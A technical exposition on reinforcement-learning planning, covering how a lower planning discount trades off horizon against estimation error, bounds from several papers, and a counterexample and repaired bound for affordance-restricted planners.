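The basic bound applies to this class because the class doesn't depend on the samples. The definition has to keep the rewards fixed, because if they could vary along with the transitions, every policy would be optimal in some model at every discount factor.

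To find the class for the machine, we keep its rewards (1 for running fast, 0.8 for slow, 0.1 for limping on when faulty, 0 for repair) and allow any transition probabilities. Below a planning discount of 0.1, only running fast and limping on can be optimal, because this policy takes the higher immediate reward in each state. Between 0.1 and 2/9, running fast and repairing can also be optimal if the repair works well enough. Above 2/9, all four policies can be optimal.

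The class never loses a member as the discount rises. To prove this, Jiang and colleagues take a policy that is optimal under some transition function $P$ at discount $\gamma$, and construct another transition function under which it is optimal at a larger discount $\gamma'$. In the new environment, the agent stays where it is with probability $\alpha$ at every step and otherwise moves as $P$ prescribes. The value $V'$ of any policy, with $a=\pi(s)$, then satisfies

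$$V'(s)=R(s,a)+\gamma'\alpha V'(s)+\gamma'(1-\alpha)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V'(s').$$

Moving the middle term to the left and dividing by $1-\gamma'\alpha$ gives

$$V'(s)=\frac{R(s,a)}{1-\gamma'\alpha}+\frac{\gamma'(1-\alpha)}{1-\gamma'\alpha}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V'(s').$$

With $\alpha=(1-\gamma/\gamma')/(1-\gamma)$, the fraction in front of the sum equals $\gamma$. The equation is then the Bellman equation of the original environment at discount $\gamma$, with every reward multiplied by $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma')$. Every policy's value is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking of policies, including which one is optimal, does not change. For example, raising the discount from 0.5 to 0.9 requires $\alpha=8/9$. The agent then spends an average of nine steps at each stop, and all values are five times as large.

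At discount 0 the class contains exactly one policy, provided no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward. For discounts close enough to 1, it contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, provided some state cannot earn the highest reward available anywhere. The proof uses a state $s^*$ that offers the highest reward and a state $s'$ whose best reward is lower. The policy takes the best immediate action in these two states and can do anything elsewhere. The transition function sends the agent to $s^*$ forever if it follows the policy and to $s'$ forever if it deviates. With enough weight on the future, no immediate gain makes up for ending in $s'$. Without a state like $s'$, every state would offer the highest reward, and only policies that always collect it could be optimal. With ten states and two actions, the class grows from one policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

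### A bound with two terms

With $n$ samples for each state-action pair and known, non-negative rewards, Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the planning loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The formula is easier to read in terms of horizons. Let $H=1/(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})$ be the evaluation horizon, $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ the planning horizon, and $c$ the square root. The bound is then

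$$R_{\max}\left(H-h+2ch^2\right).$$

The proof adds one step to the basic bound. Lowering the discount from $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to $\gamma$ can only reduce a policy's value, because the rewards are non-negative, and it reduces it by at most $R_{\max}(H-h)$, the total weight it takes away from future rewards. At any state, therefore,

$$V_{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}^{\pi^*}-V_{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}^{\hat\pi}\le R_{\max}(H-h)+V_\gamma^{\pi^*}-V_\gamma^{\hat\pi}.$$

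Both values on the right use the planning discount. At that discount, $\pi^*$ can do no better than the optimal policy for that discount, so the two values differ by at most the estimation error of a planner with horizon $h$, which the basic bound limits to $2ch^2R_{\max}$.

If we hold the logarithm fixed, the bound is smallest where the derivative $-1+4ch$ is zero, at

$$h=\frac{1}{4c},$$

or at $H$ if this is larger than $H$. (No horizon can be below 1, so a $c$ above 1/4 means planning for the immediate reward alone.) The recommended horizon grows with the square root of $n$. For ten states, two actions, a failure probability of 0.05 and all 1,024 policies, a horizon of 10 needs about 10,900 samples per pair and a horizon of 100 needs about 1.09 million.

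Substituting $h=1/(4c)$ into the bound gives $R_{\max}(H-h/2)$. Since $h$ is at most $H$, the bound is at least half the maximum possible value whenever a shorter horizon minimizes it. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ and 10,900 samples per pair, shortening the horizon from 100 to 10 lowers the bound from 500 to 95, but no policy can lose more than 100.

The first term is often far above the true cost of a short horizon. With the true model, a planner for the machine chooses as follows when the evaluation discount is 0.9:

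| Planning discount | Policy chosen | True loss | First term, $H-h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | fast, limp on | 4.625 | 9 to 8.75 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | fast, repair | 1.375 | 8.75 to 8 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | slow, repair | 0 | 8 to 0 |

Any planning discount above 0.5 costs nothing here, because the planner still sees far enough ahead to find the best policy.

The second term always grows with $h$, but the real estimation error may not. Suppose again that the operator draws ten samples per pair and that only the count for fast running is off. At a planning discount of 0.9, the planner wrongly prefers running fast if the machine survives at least eight of the ten sampled runs, which has a probability of 5.5 per cent. At 0.6, it takes only six, and the probability rises to 38 per cent. A shorter horizon gives less weight to the future faults that make running fast a bad idea, so a smaller error in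 the data is enough to mislead the planner.

### Experiments on random problems

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount of 0.99. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states with random probabilities, and the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. For each problem they created 1,000 datasets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories, each ten steps long with random actions. They then planned with eleven discounts from 0 to 0.99 and measured the true loss, averaged over states.

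The loss was U-shaped in the planning discount because very short horizons ignored too much of the future and very long ones fitted the policy to errors in the model. The best planning discount, averaged over all problems, stayed between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. In almost every individual problem, the best discount also correlated positively with the amount of data. In a similar test with known rewards, the policy's value in the learned model kept improving as the planning discount rose, but its true value improved and then got worse, as with an overfitted classifier.

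These results match the trend of the bound, but the bound is far larger than the losses plotted for a typical problem, which were below 5. This is because fifty trajectories give only 25 samples per state-action pair on average. Even if every pair had exactly 25, the bound would be lowest at a planning discount of 0, where it is 99.7, and would exceed 100 at any planning discount of 0.5 or more. With five trajectories, it exceeds 100 at every planning discount. The experiments also estimated the rewards, which the theorem treats as known.

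A second test used RockSample, a standard planning problem with hidden information. Its state space is too large for exact planning, so the planner used UCT, a search method that simulates possible futures from the current state. The simulator was accurate, and the error came from simulating only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward in each case, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. The same trade-off appears here, although the theorem doesn't cover this setting.

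In practice nobody knows the best planning discount in advance. Jiang and colleagues tried 3-fold cross-validation, which splits the observed transitions at random into three parts. For each candidate discount, the planner computes a policy from two parts and evaluates it, at the evaluation discount, in a model built from the third. It repeats this with each part held out in turn and keeps the discount with the best average score. Over 10,000 random problems, the loss came close to that of the best fixed discount at every data size, while each fixed discount did badly at some size. The validation scores are biased, however, because a small validation set makes the environment look less random than it is, which can make a short-sighted policy score too well.

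If the discount is chosen from eleven candidates, the guarantee requires a further union bound, which adds $\ln 11$, or about 2.4, to the logarithm.

### Class size or horizon factors

Jiang and colleagues attribute the benefit of a short horizon to the smaller policy class. But in their bound, the class size appears only in a logarithm under a square root, while the planning horizon $h$ also appears squared outside the root. Increasing $h$ from 1 to 100 multiplies $h^2$ by 10,000, whereas going from one policy to 1,024 in the ten-state example multiplies the square root by 1.43.

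Most of the growth in the class also happens at short horizons. In the construction for large discounts, the policy's actions are certain to be optimal once $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the reward gap between $s^*$ and $s'$ exceeds the largest immediate gain from deviating, which is at most 1. If $s'$ is the state with the lowest best reward, the gap averages about 0.68 in the random problems, so in a typical problem a discount of 0.6 is enough for the class to contain 256 policies. Raising the discount from 0.6 to 0.99 can enlarge the class at most fourfold, which increases the square root by less than 6 per cent, while $h^2$ grows by a factor of 1,600.

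The formula for the best horizon confirms this. At 10,900 samples per pair, it gives a horizon of 10 with all 1,024 policies and about 14 with a single policy. But with a single policy, there is no real estimation error for a shorter horizon to reduce.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure how the policy class grows with the discount factor $\gamma$. They took problems like those of Jiang and colleagues, kept the rewards fixed, drew random transition functions, and counted the distinct optimal policies until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new one. The count rose smoothly, roughly as $11e^\gamma-10$, which gives about 8 policies at $\gamma=0.5$ and 20 at $\gamma=0.99$.

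These counts can't be the size of $\Pi_{R,\gamma}$, which contains at least 256 policies at 0.99 whenever the reward gap exceeds about 0.01. Random sampling misses most of them because they arise only under unusual transition functions, in which one action leads permanently to a good state and another to a bad one. The sampled transition functions scatter the agent over five states at every step, so an action's effects soon fade. The counts may still indicate roughly how many different policies a planner tends to choose in such problems, but the theorem as stated requires the size of the full class.

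Arumugam and colleagues inserted their estimate into the bound and found that a planning discount of 0 was best below 50,000 samples and the full evaluation discount was best above 900,000. The upper threshold agrees with the formula, which gives about 900,000 samples per pair for a failure probability of 0.01. The lower threshold disagrees, because with the same class sizes the formula gives a best discount of 0 only up to about 100 samples per pair, and a best horizon of about 24 at 50,000. Arumugam and colleagues also note that the estimated shape of the class barely affects the result, which is another sign that the horizon factors dominate.

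They tested two further ways of limiting a planner, and both gave the same U-shape. One was to plan for a policy that takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$. They prove that this costs at most

$$\frac{\epsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\epsilon))}.$$

At an evaluation discount of 0.99 and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is 91.7, the same as the first term of the two-term bound for a planning horizon of 8.3. The results looked almost like a mirror image of those for the discount. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that random actions may work by shortening the effective horizon, since they make future states less predictable.

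They also limited the policy directly, without changing the horizon. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they learned a model from 40,000 episodes and used it to train neural-network policies with 1 to 2,000 units in the hidden layer. Performance in the learned model kept improving as the networks grew, but performance in the real environment fell beyond about 250 units. A richer policy class can therefore cause overfitting by itself, even though the horizon factors explain most of the trade-off in Jiang and colleagues' bound.

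### An explanation without a policy count

Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, had already derived a similar trade-off that does not depend on how many policies the planner can choose from. They studied planners that have an exact model of the environment but can only approximate the value function, for example with a few hand-chosen features. Their bound has the same first term, $R_{\max}(H-h)$. The second term, $2\beta h^3\varepsilon R_{\max}$, bounds the approximation error, where $\beta$ is the planning discount and $\varepsilon$ is the error of a single approximation step as a fraction of the largest possible value. For an evaluation discount of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sum is smallest at a planning discount of about 0.77.

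Petrik and Scherrer did not think the horizon factors fully explained the benefit either. In any fixed problem, values grow at most in proportion to $h$, so the approximation error does too, and a bound that grows with $h^3$ must be far too large at long horizons. The term $2ch^2$ is also too large at long horizons, since it exceeds the largest possible value at the planning discount once $h$ is above $1/(2c)$.

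The recommended horizon depends heavily on this exponent. The sharper analysis by Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues suggests an estimation term that grows with $h^{3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A bound of the form $H-h+kh^{3/2}$, with $k$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, is smallest at $h=4/(9k^2)$, which is proportional to $n$. Doubling the data would then double the recommended horizon, whereas $1/(4c)$ would grow by only 41 per cent. The formula $h=1/(4c)$ is therefore specific to one proof, and a planner that followed it literally would probably use too short a horizon.

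Petrik and Scherrer explain the remaining benefit by sparse rewards. In Tetris, a player clears a line only about once every 2.5 moves, while approximation errors occur at every move, so a smaller discount can remove more error than reward. Their planner cleared slightly more than 20,000 lines per game on average with discounts between 0.84 and 0.88, compared with about 4,000 with a discount of 1, even though later lines count fully toward the score.

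### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation means adding a preference for simple or moderate solutions so that a learner fits less of the noise in its data. Two further lines of work describe a smaller discount factor as a form of regularisation.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied temporal-difference learning, which estimates values directly from observed transitions without building a model. For an observed transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves the estimate $\hat V(s)$ towards $r+\gamma\hat V(s')$. A simple rearrangement splits this update in two:

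$$r+\gamma\hat V(s')-\hat V(s)=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\left[\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}{\gamma}r+\gamma_{\text{eval}}\hat V(s')-\hat V(s)-\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{\gamma}\hat V(s)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is an update at the full evaluation discount, with slightly larger rewards and an extra term that pulls $\hat V(s)$ towards zero. A penalty of $\lambda\hat V(s)^2$ with $\lambda=(\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$ would produce the same pull. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 is therefore the same as adding a penalty with $\lambda=0.05$.

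In their first experiments the agent had no policy to choose. It only estimated the values of one fixed policy, which moved at random on a four-by-four grid. Averaged over 1,000 random problems with an evaluation discount of 0.99, a smaller discount made the estimates much more accurate when data were scarce. A smaller discount can therefore help even when the size of the policy class plays no role. (The measure here was the error in the values, which need not translate into planning loss, but a further experiment in which the agent did improve its policy gave a similar result.)

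The penalty from a smaller discount applies to each state in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so Amit and colleagues expected a smaller discount to help less when the data cover the states unevenly. Their experiments confirmed this. A smaller discount helped more when the agent moved slowly through the state space, since a short record then represents the whole space poorly. An ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well on the grids. In simulated robot tasks with at most 200,000 steps of data, either method could do better, and the best discount varied widely between tasks.

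For planners that do build a model, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, offer an alternative to the usual view that a smaller discount just ignores delayed effects. An earlier paper, *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gives the underlying equivalence. Let $\epsilon=(\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma)/\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. Planning with the smaller discount produces the same policy as planning with the full discount in a model that replaces each estimated distribution $\hat P$ by

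$$(1-\epsilon)\hat P+\epsilon\, U,$$

where $U$ gives every state the same probability. The reason is that $\gamma_{\text{eval}}(1-\epsilon)=\gamma$, so the first part is ordinary planning at the smaller discount. The second part adds the same amount to the value of every action in every state, which can't change which action is best.

Mixing in a uniform distribution has the same effect as adding invented observations spread evenly over all next states. In Bayesian terms, this is a uniform prior. But because $\epsilon$ is the same for every state-action pair, the number of invented observations is proportional to the number of real ones. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 adds one invented observation for every ten real ones, so a pair with 1,000 real observations gets 100 invented ones and a pair with ten gets one.

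A sensible prior would instead weaken as data accumulate. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) describes this mismatch as an unintended consequence and proposes setting the strength separately for each state-action pair. The problem arises with trajectories, which visit some pairs much more often than others, but not in the theorem's setting, where every pair has the same number of samples.

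### Data from related tasks

If a short horizon makes up for a poor model, data from other sources should allow a longer one. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, studied an agent that faces $T$ tasks in turn. The tasks share states, actions and rewards, and their transition probabilities all lie within a distance $\sigma$ of an unknown common average. In each task the agent draws $m$ samples per pair and mixes the resulting frequencies with the average of its estimates from earlier tasks. The weight on the earlier tasks is

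$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{\sigma^2(1+1/t)m+1},$$

which is close to 1 when the tasks are nearly identical and falls as the current task supplies more data.

Their bound on the average planning loss has the same first term as the bound of Jiang and colleagues but a different second term, the estimation term. If all tasks are identical, this term shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{mT}$, as if the agent had collected all the samples in one task. If the tasks have little in common, it shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt m$, as it would without sharing.

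Khetarpal and colleagues bound the error of each transition probability separately, which replaces the logarithm of the class size by a factor of $|S|$ outside the square root. They accept the looser result because it is easier to use. The policy class has then disappeared from the bound, but the trade-off between a short and a long horizon remains. As a function of the planning discount, the bound has the form

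$$H-h+C\gamma h^2,$$

where $C$ collects everything that does not depend on $\gamma$. It is smallest at $\gamma=(1-C)/(1+C)$, or $h=1/(2C)+1/2$, which for $C=2c$ is half a step longer than the single-task formula. (The paper uses this solution only for $C$ between 1/2 and 1 and sets the discount to 1 for smaller values. But the bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the solution holds for every $C$ between 0 and 1.)

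The method was tested on 15 closely related random tasks, each with ten states, two actions and only five samples per state-action pair. After a few tasks the best planning discount was below 0.5, and by the end it was above 0.7. With loosely related tasks, the best discount stayed near 0.5 and the loss barely improved. Schedules that raised the discount as tasks accumulated did much better than always planning at 0.99, and about as well as the best fixed discount chosen with hindsight. The schedule based on the bound needed a constant of 0.25 to 0.5 added to its discount, because the bound alone gives values that are too small in practice.

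### Bounds that use the structure of the problem

For the machine, planning at a discount of 0.5 causes no loss, but the first term of the two-term bound is 8. *On shallow planning under partial observability* replaces this term with one that depends on how much is at stake. The paper measures the planner against the Blackwell discount $\gamma_B$, above which the optimal policy no longer changes. For the machine, $\gamma_B$ is 0.5.

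Two quantities describe the structure. The value-function variation $\kappa$ is the largest difference in value between two states under the policy that is optimal for the planning discount. The action variation $\delta$ is the largest total difference between the next-state distributions of two actions in the same state, which is 0 if actions have no influence on what happens next and at most 2. Jiang, Singh and Tewari had used both in 2016 to bound the cost of a short horizon with an exact model. The newer paper computes $\delta$ only over states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies disagree, so the cost falls to zero when they agree everywhere. It then adds the effect of the learned model, with $\hat\delta$ as the action variation over states where the learned and true models lead to different choices:

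$$\kappa\,\frac{\gamma_B-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}\left[f(\delta)+f(\hat\delta)\right]+\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}\,\hat\epsilon,\qquad f(x)=\frac{x/2}{1-\gamma_B(1-x/2)}.$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the actual estimation error at the planning discount.

The argument works for any evaluation discount in place of $\gamma_B$, so we can apply it to the machine with an evaluation discount of 0.9. At a planning discount of 0.4, planning with the true model gives the policy of running fast and repairing. The values of the two states then differ by 1, and the next-state distributions for fast and slow running differ by 0.8 in total. The bound is 4.35, while the older first term gives 8.33 and the true loss is 1.375.

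This gain has a price, because the new bound multiplies the estimation error by the ratio of the two horizons, while the older one counts it once. If both bounds use the same $\hat\epsilon$, the new one is at least as tight exactly when

$$\hat\epsilon\le\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\kappa\left[f(\delta)+f(\hat\delta)\right].$$

The condition holds when the learned model leads to little loss and the states have similar values. It fails for every $\hat\epsilon$ if both actions fully determine the next state, which makes both values of $f$ equal to 1, and $\kappa$ exceeds half the largest possible value at the planning discount. An agent can't check the condition from data alone, since $\kappa$, $\delta$ and $\hat\epsilon$ all depend on the true environment. The bound is more useful for explaining which problems suit a short horizon. In the random problems of Jiang and colleagues, for example,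 each action can lead to half the states, which limits how much the states can differ in value and helps explain why such small planning discounts did well.

The paper applies the same idea to agents that cannot fully observe the state and must act on a summary of their past observations. Each summary stands for a mixture of possible states, and averaging over the mixture evens out differences. The paper proves that the action variation between summaries is never larger than between the underlying states. The value-function variation also tends to be smaller, provided the agent's policy still performs well in the underlying environment.

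In 10,000 random ten-state problems, merging states into fewer observations lowered the typical Blackwell discount. When all ten states looked the same, planning for the immediate reward alone was optimal. The results were less uniform for a learning agent that balances a pole on a cart. With exact sensors, the longest horizon earned the most reward. With moderate noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise, the agent failed at every discount.

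## Restricting which actions are allowed

A planner can remove policies directly by forbidding some actions in some states, as well as indirectly by using a smaller planning discount. *What can I do here?* restricts the planner to actions that reliably have their intended effect and gives a theorem bounding the resulting planning loss. The theorem is false as stated because it omits the restriction loss, and a two-state environment is enough to give a counterexample. Adding this term makes the bound correct and also improves its fit to the paper's experiments.

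### Intents and affordance sets

"Affordance" is a term from psychology for an action that an environment makes possible for a particular animal. Water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. To make this precise, *What can I do here?* gives each action $a$ an intent $I_a$, which assigns to each state the distribution over next states that the action should produce. The action satisfies its intent in state $s$ to degree $\varepsilon$ if

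$$\frac12\sum_{s'}\left|I_a(s'\mid s)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no next state in common. An affordance set $\mathcal{AF}$ consists of state-action pairs that satisfy their intents to a chosen degree, and $\mathcal{AF}(s)$ is the set of actions it allows in state $s$. Every state must have at least one allowed action. The planner learns a model of only the pairs in $\mathcal{AF}$ and treats all others as impossible.

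On a grid, for example, the intent of "move left" could be to arrive one cell to the left. A robot standing against the left wall can't do that, so the affordance set omits the pair of that position and "move left".

Intents do not involve rewards. In the paper's example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone about to go to bed. One affordance set can therefore serve many tasks, but a task may require an unreliable action and have no use for a reliable one.

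The machine from the earlier examples shows the risk. Suppose that running it (fast or slow) or repairing it is meant to leave it working, and that limping on is meant to leave it faulty. The distances are then 0.5 for running fast, 0.1 for running slow, 0.5 for repair and 0 for limping on. A threshold of 0.2 allows only running slow and limping on. It excludes repair because repair fails half the time, even though the optimal policy uses it. The resulting loss from the faulty state is 4.625.

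### Counting the allowed policies

A deterministic policy picks one allowed action in each state, so the number of allowed policies is a product:

$$|\Pi_{\mathcal{AF}}|=\prod_{s}|\mathcal{AF}(s)|,\qquad \ln|\Pi_{\mathcal{AF}}|=\sum_s\ln|\mathcal{AF}(s)|.$$

A 19 by 19 grid has 361 cells. With four actions allowed in each cell, the logarithm of the number of policies is about 500. Allowing only two halves it to about 250. With $\delta=0.05$ and the same number of samples per state-action pair, this lowers the estimation term of the basic bound by about 29 per cent. Alternatively, about half as many samples per pair give the same bound. Since there are also half as many pairs to sample, the total number of samples then falls by about three quarters.

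*What can I do here?* uses a slightly different policy class, which contains every policy that is optimal in some MDP over the allowed pairs, plus the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the true environment, whether or not $\pi^*$ is allowed. The definition does not fix the rewards, so the class includes every allowed deterministic policy, because each is optimal when its own actions earn 1 and all others earn 0. The class therefore consists of the deterministic policies counted above and $\pi^*$, along with policies that randomise between equally good actions, which the count ignores.

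The paper makes two remarks about the size of this class, and neither holds in general. The first is that the class has one member if every state allows only one action, but it has two if $\pi^*$ is not the allowed policy. The second is that an affordance set with at least as many state-action pairs as another always has at least as many policies. Suppose there are three states with five actions each. Allowing two actions in every state gives six pairs and $2\times2\times2=8$ policies, while allowing five actions in one state and one in each of the others gives seven pairs but only $5\times1\times1=5$ policies. Including $\pi^*$ adds at most one to either count, so the second set still has fewer policies.

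The second remark is true for nested sets. If one affordance set contains another, the larger set allows every policy that the smaller one allows. For a fixed collection of intents, lowering the threshold produces nested sets, so a stricter threshold never enlarges the policy class.

### The planning-loss theorem

With $n$ samples for each allowed pair, the theorem gives the following bound on the planning loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

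$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\gamma\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{AF}||\Pi_{\mathcal I}|/\delta)}{2n}}\right).$$

Here $\Pi_{\mathcal I}$ is the paper's policy class. The square root is the one in the basic bound, with the allowed pairs in place of all pairs. The term $2\gamma\varepsilon$ arises because the proof uses an intermediate model, called the intended model, which has the true rewards but whose transitions follow the intents exactly. The proof compares the true environment with the intended model, and the intended model with the learned one.

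The paper uses $\varepsilon$ in two different ways. The definition of an affordance set uses it as a threshold on the total variation distance for allowed pairs only. The proof of the planning-loss theorem relies on an earlier theorem about planning with the intents alone, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest value of $\sum_{s'}|I_a-P|$, which is twice the total variation distance, over all pairs, allowed or not. The text around the planning-loss theorem still treats $\varepsilon$ as the threshold.

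Under either meaning, the $\varepsilon$ term is useful only when the intents are very accurate. With rewards up to 1 and a discount of 0.9, the term equals $360\varepsilon$, which exceeds 10, the largest value any policy can have, once $\varepsilon$ is above 0.028.

A more serious problem is that excluding actions never raises the bound. If $\varepsilon$ is the threshold, a stricter threshold lowers both terms. If $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all pairs, it depends only on the intents, and a smaller set of actions still lowers the logarithm. The bound is therefore always lowest for the strictest set that leaves every state at least one action, whereas the paper describes a trade-off in which some intermediate set is best for a given amount of data.

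### A two-state counterexample

An example environment has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and a discount factor of 0.9. In $s_0$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 1. It then moves the agent to $s_1$ with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves it in $s_0$. Action $a_2$ gives a reward of 0 and always leaves the agent in $s_0$. From $s_1$, the agent receives a reward of 0 and returns to $s_0$.

The best policy takes $a_1$ every time. Its value from $s_0$ satisfies

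$$V=1+0.9\,(0.99\,V+0.01\times0.9\,V),$$

which gives $V=9.91$.

Now let the intent of both actions in $s_0$ be to stay there, and let the intent in $s_1$ be to return. Action $a_2$ satisfies its intent exactly, while $a_1$ misses by a total variation distance of 0.01. With a threshold of 0, only $a_2$ is allowed in $s_0$. The planner then earns nothing, so its loss is 9.91, or 99 per cent of the largest possible value. The theorem, with unlimited data, gives the following bounds:

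| Meaning of $\varepsilon$ | Its value here | Bound | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for allowed pairs | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Largest total variation over all pairs | 0.01 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| Largest summed difference over all pairs | 0.02 | 7.2 | 9.9 |

All three versions of the bound are too low. The bound also fails with finite data. With 20,000 samples per allowed pair and $\delta=0.05$, the sampling term adds less than 2.6, so even the largest version stays below the true loss. Because the allowed actions are deterministic, every dataset produces the same learned model, and the bound fails with certainty. The gap widens as the move to $s_1$ becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.001, the largest version is 0.72 and the loss is 9.99.

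The error is in the step that corresponds to the first step of the basic proof. In the basic proof, the middle bracket is never positive, because the planner chooses the policy in the class with the highest value in the learned model. *What can I do here?* makes the same argument for the policy that is optimal in the intended model, but the argument holds only if the planner can choose that policy. In the counterexample, that policy takes $a_1$, which the planner is not allowed to take. If the learned model included an accurate estimate of $a_1$, the policy would be worth 9.91 in that model and the planner's choice would be worth 0, so the bracket would be 9.91.

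The proof therefore needs an assumption that the theorem does not state, namely that an optimal policy remains allowed. Adding $\pi^*$ to the policy class does not satisfy this assumption. The union bound then covers $\pi^*$, but the planner still can't choose it, and the data contain no samples of its forbidden actions.

The proof also treats the samples as if they came from the intended model. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to averages over observed next states and assumes their mean is the value under the intents. But the agent observes transitions in the true environment, so the mean depends on the true probabilities. With unlimited data, the learned model converges to the true environment, and its best policy may not be the best for the intended model. This mistake is less serious than the missing assumption. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest total variation distance over all pairs,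 correcting the mistake replaces $2\gamma\varepsilon$ with $3\gamma\varepsilon$.

### The repaired bound

A correct bound does not need the intended model at all. The allowed pairs form an MDP of their own, so one allowed policy, $\pi_{\mathcal{AF}}$, is the best from every state. As with any policy class, the loss at each state is the restriction loss, $V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi_{\mathcal{AF}}}$, plus the estimation error, $V^{\pi_{\mathcal{AF}}}-V^{\hat\pi}$. The estimation error compares two allowed policies, so the four steps of the basic proof apply to it, with the allowed pairs in place of all pairs. If the affordance set does not depend on the samples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the planning loss is at most

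$$\max_s\left[V^{\pi^*}(s)-V^{\pi_{\mathcal{AF}}}(s)\right]+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{AF}||\Pi_{\mathcal{AF}}|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The intents now matter only because they determine which actions are allowed. If an optimal policy is still allowed, the restriction loss is zero, however inaccurate the intents are. In the counterexample, the restriction loss is 9.91, and with unlimited data the bound equals the true loss.

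We can bound the restriction loss by looking at single actions. Suppose every state keeps an action whose value, followed by optimal behaviour, is within $\eta$ of the best. Let $\pi$ be the policy that always takes such an action, and let $D$ be its largest loss from any state. In each state, $\pi$ gives up at most $\eta$ immediately and at most $\gamma D$ afterwards. So $D\le\eta+\gamma D$, and

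$$\max_s\left[V^{\pi^*}(s)-V^{\pi_{\mathcal{AF}}}(s)\right]\le\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the counterexample, taking $a_2$ once and then behaving optimally loses 0.991 in value. Multiplying by the effective horizon of 10 gives 9.91, the exact restriction loss. Requiring the machine to always run fast gives $\eta=0.25$, so the bound is 2.5, while the true restriction loss is 1.375. A good affordance set therefore needs actions of nearly optimal value, which a close match between an action and its intent does not guarantee.

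An agent usually doesn't know these values in advance, but expert demonstrations can help. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies this for language models that train on expert text before they improve by trial and error. The models' regret splits exactly into a pruning error, from removing actions, and the error of learning with the remaining actions. The repaired bound has the same split, but the paper measures it from a start state and averages over tasks.

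Their theorem also bounds the pruning error. Let $N$ be the total number of actions and $k$ the size of the smallest subset that is within $\epsilon$ of optimal on every task. With a number of demonstrations proportional to

$$\frac{k\ln(N/\delta)}{\sigma},$$

the average pruning error is at most $\epsilon(1-\sigma)+\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\sigma$ sets the accuracy. For example, suppose 8 of 75 actions are enough for optimal behaviour, the discount is 0.9 and $\delta=0.05$. Then $\sigma=0.01$ limits the pruning error to 0.1 and requires about 5,900 demonstrations, up to a constant factor. To use the repaired bound afterwards, the planner needs fresh samples.

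Excluding impossible actions does not lower the best achievable return, but the agent may first have to find out which actions are impossible. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, analysed agents that learn this by trying actions and observing a score that determines whether each one is valid. If the score is a linear function of $d$ known features, their algorithm's total loss is at most $d$ times the length of an episode.

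### Tests on gridworlds

The experiments in *What can I do here?* show both a drawback and a benefit of excluding actions. In one experiment without sampling, the planner used the intents as its model of a small grid on which moves sometimes failed. Allowing every action gave nearly optimal results, and stricter thresholds tended to increase the loss. The loss did not rise steadily, because the remaining intents were also more accurate. When moves never failed, every state-action pair satisfied its intent and the loss was zero at every threshold.

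The main test of the theorem used a 19 by 19 grid with internal walls. The probability that a move succeeded varied by state, from 0.1 to 1. The agent collected trajectories of ten random actions, each from a random starting cell, and estimated transition probabilities by counting. For state-action pairs it had never tried, it assumed all next states were equally likely. It then planned with only the allowed pairs, and the researchers compared its policy with the optimal one. They repeated the test ten times for each setting.

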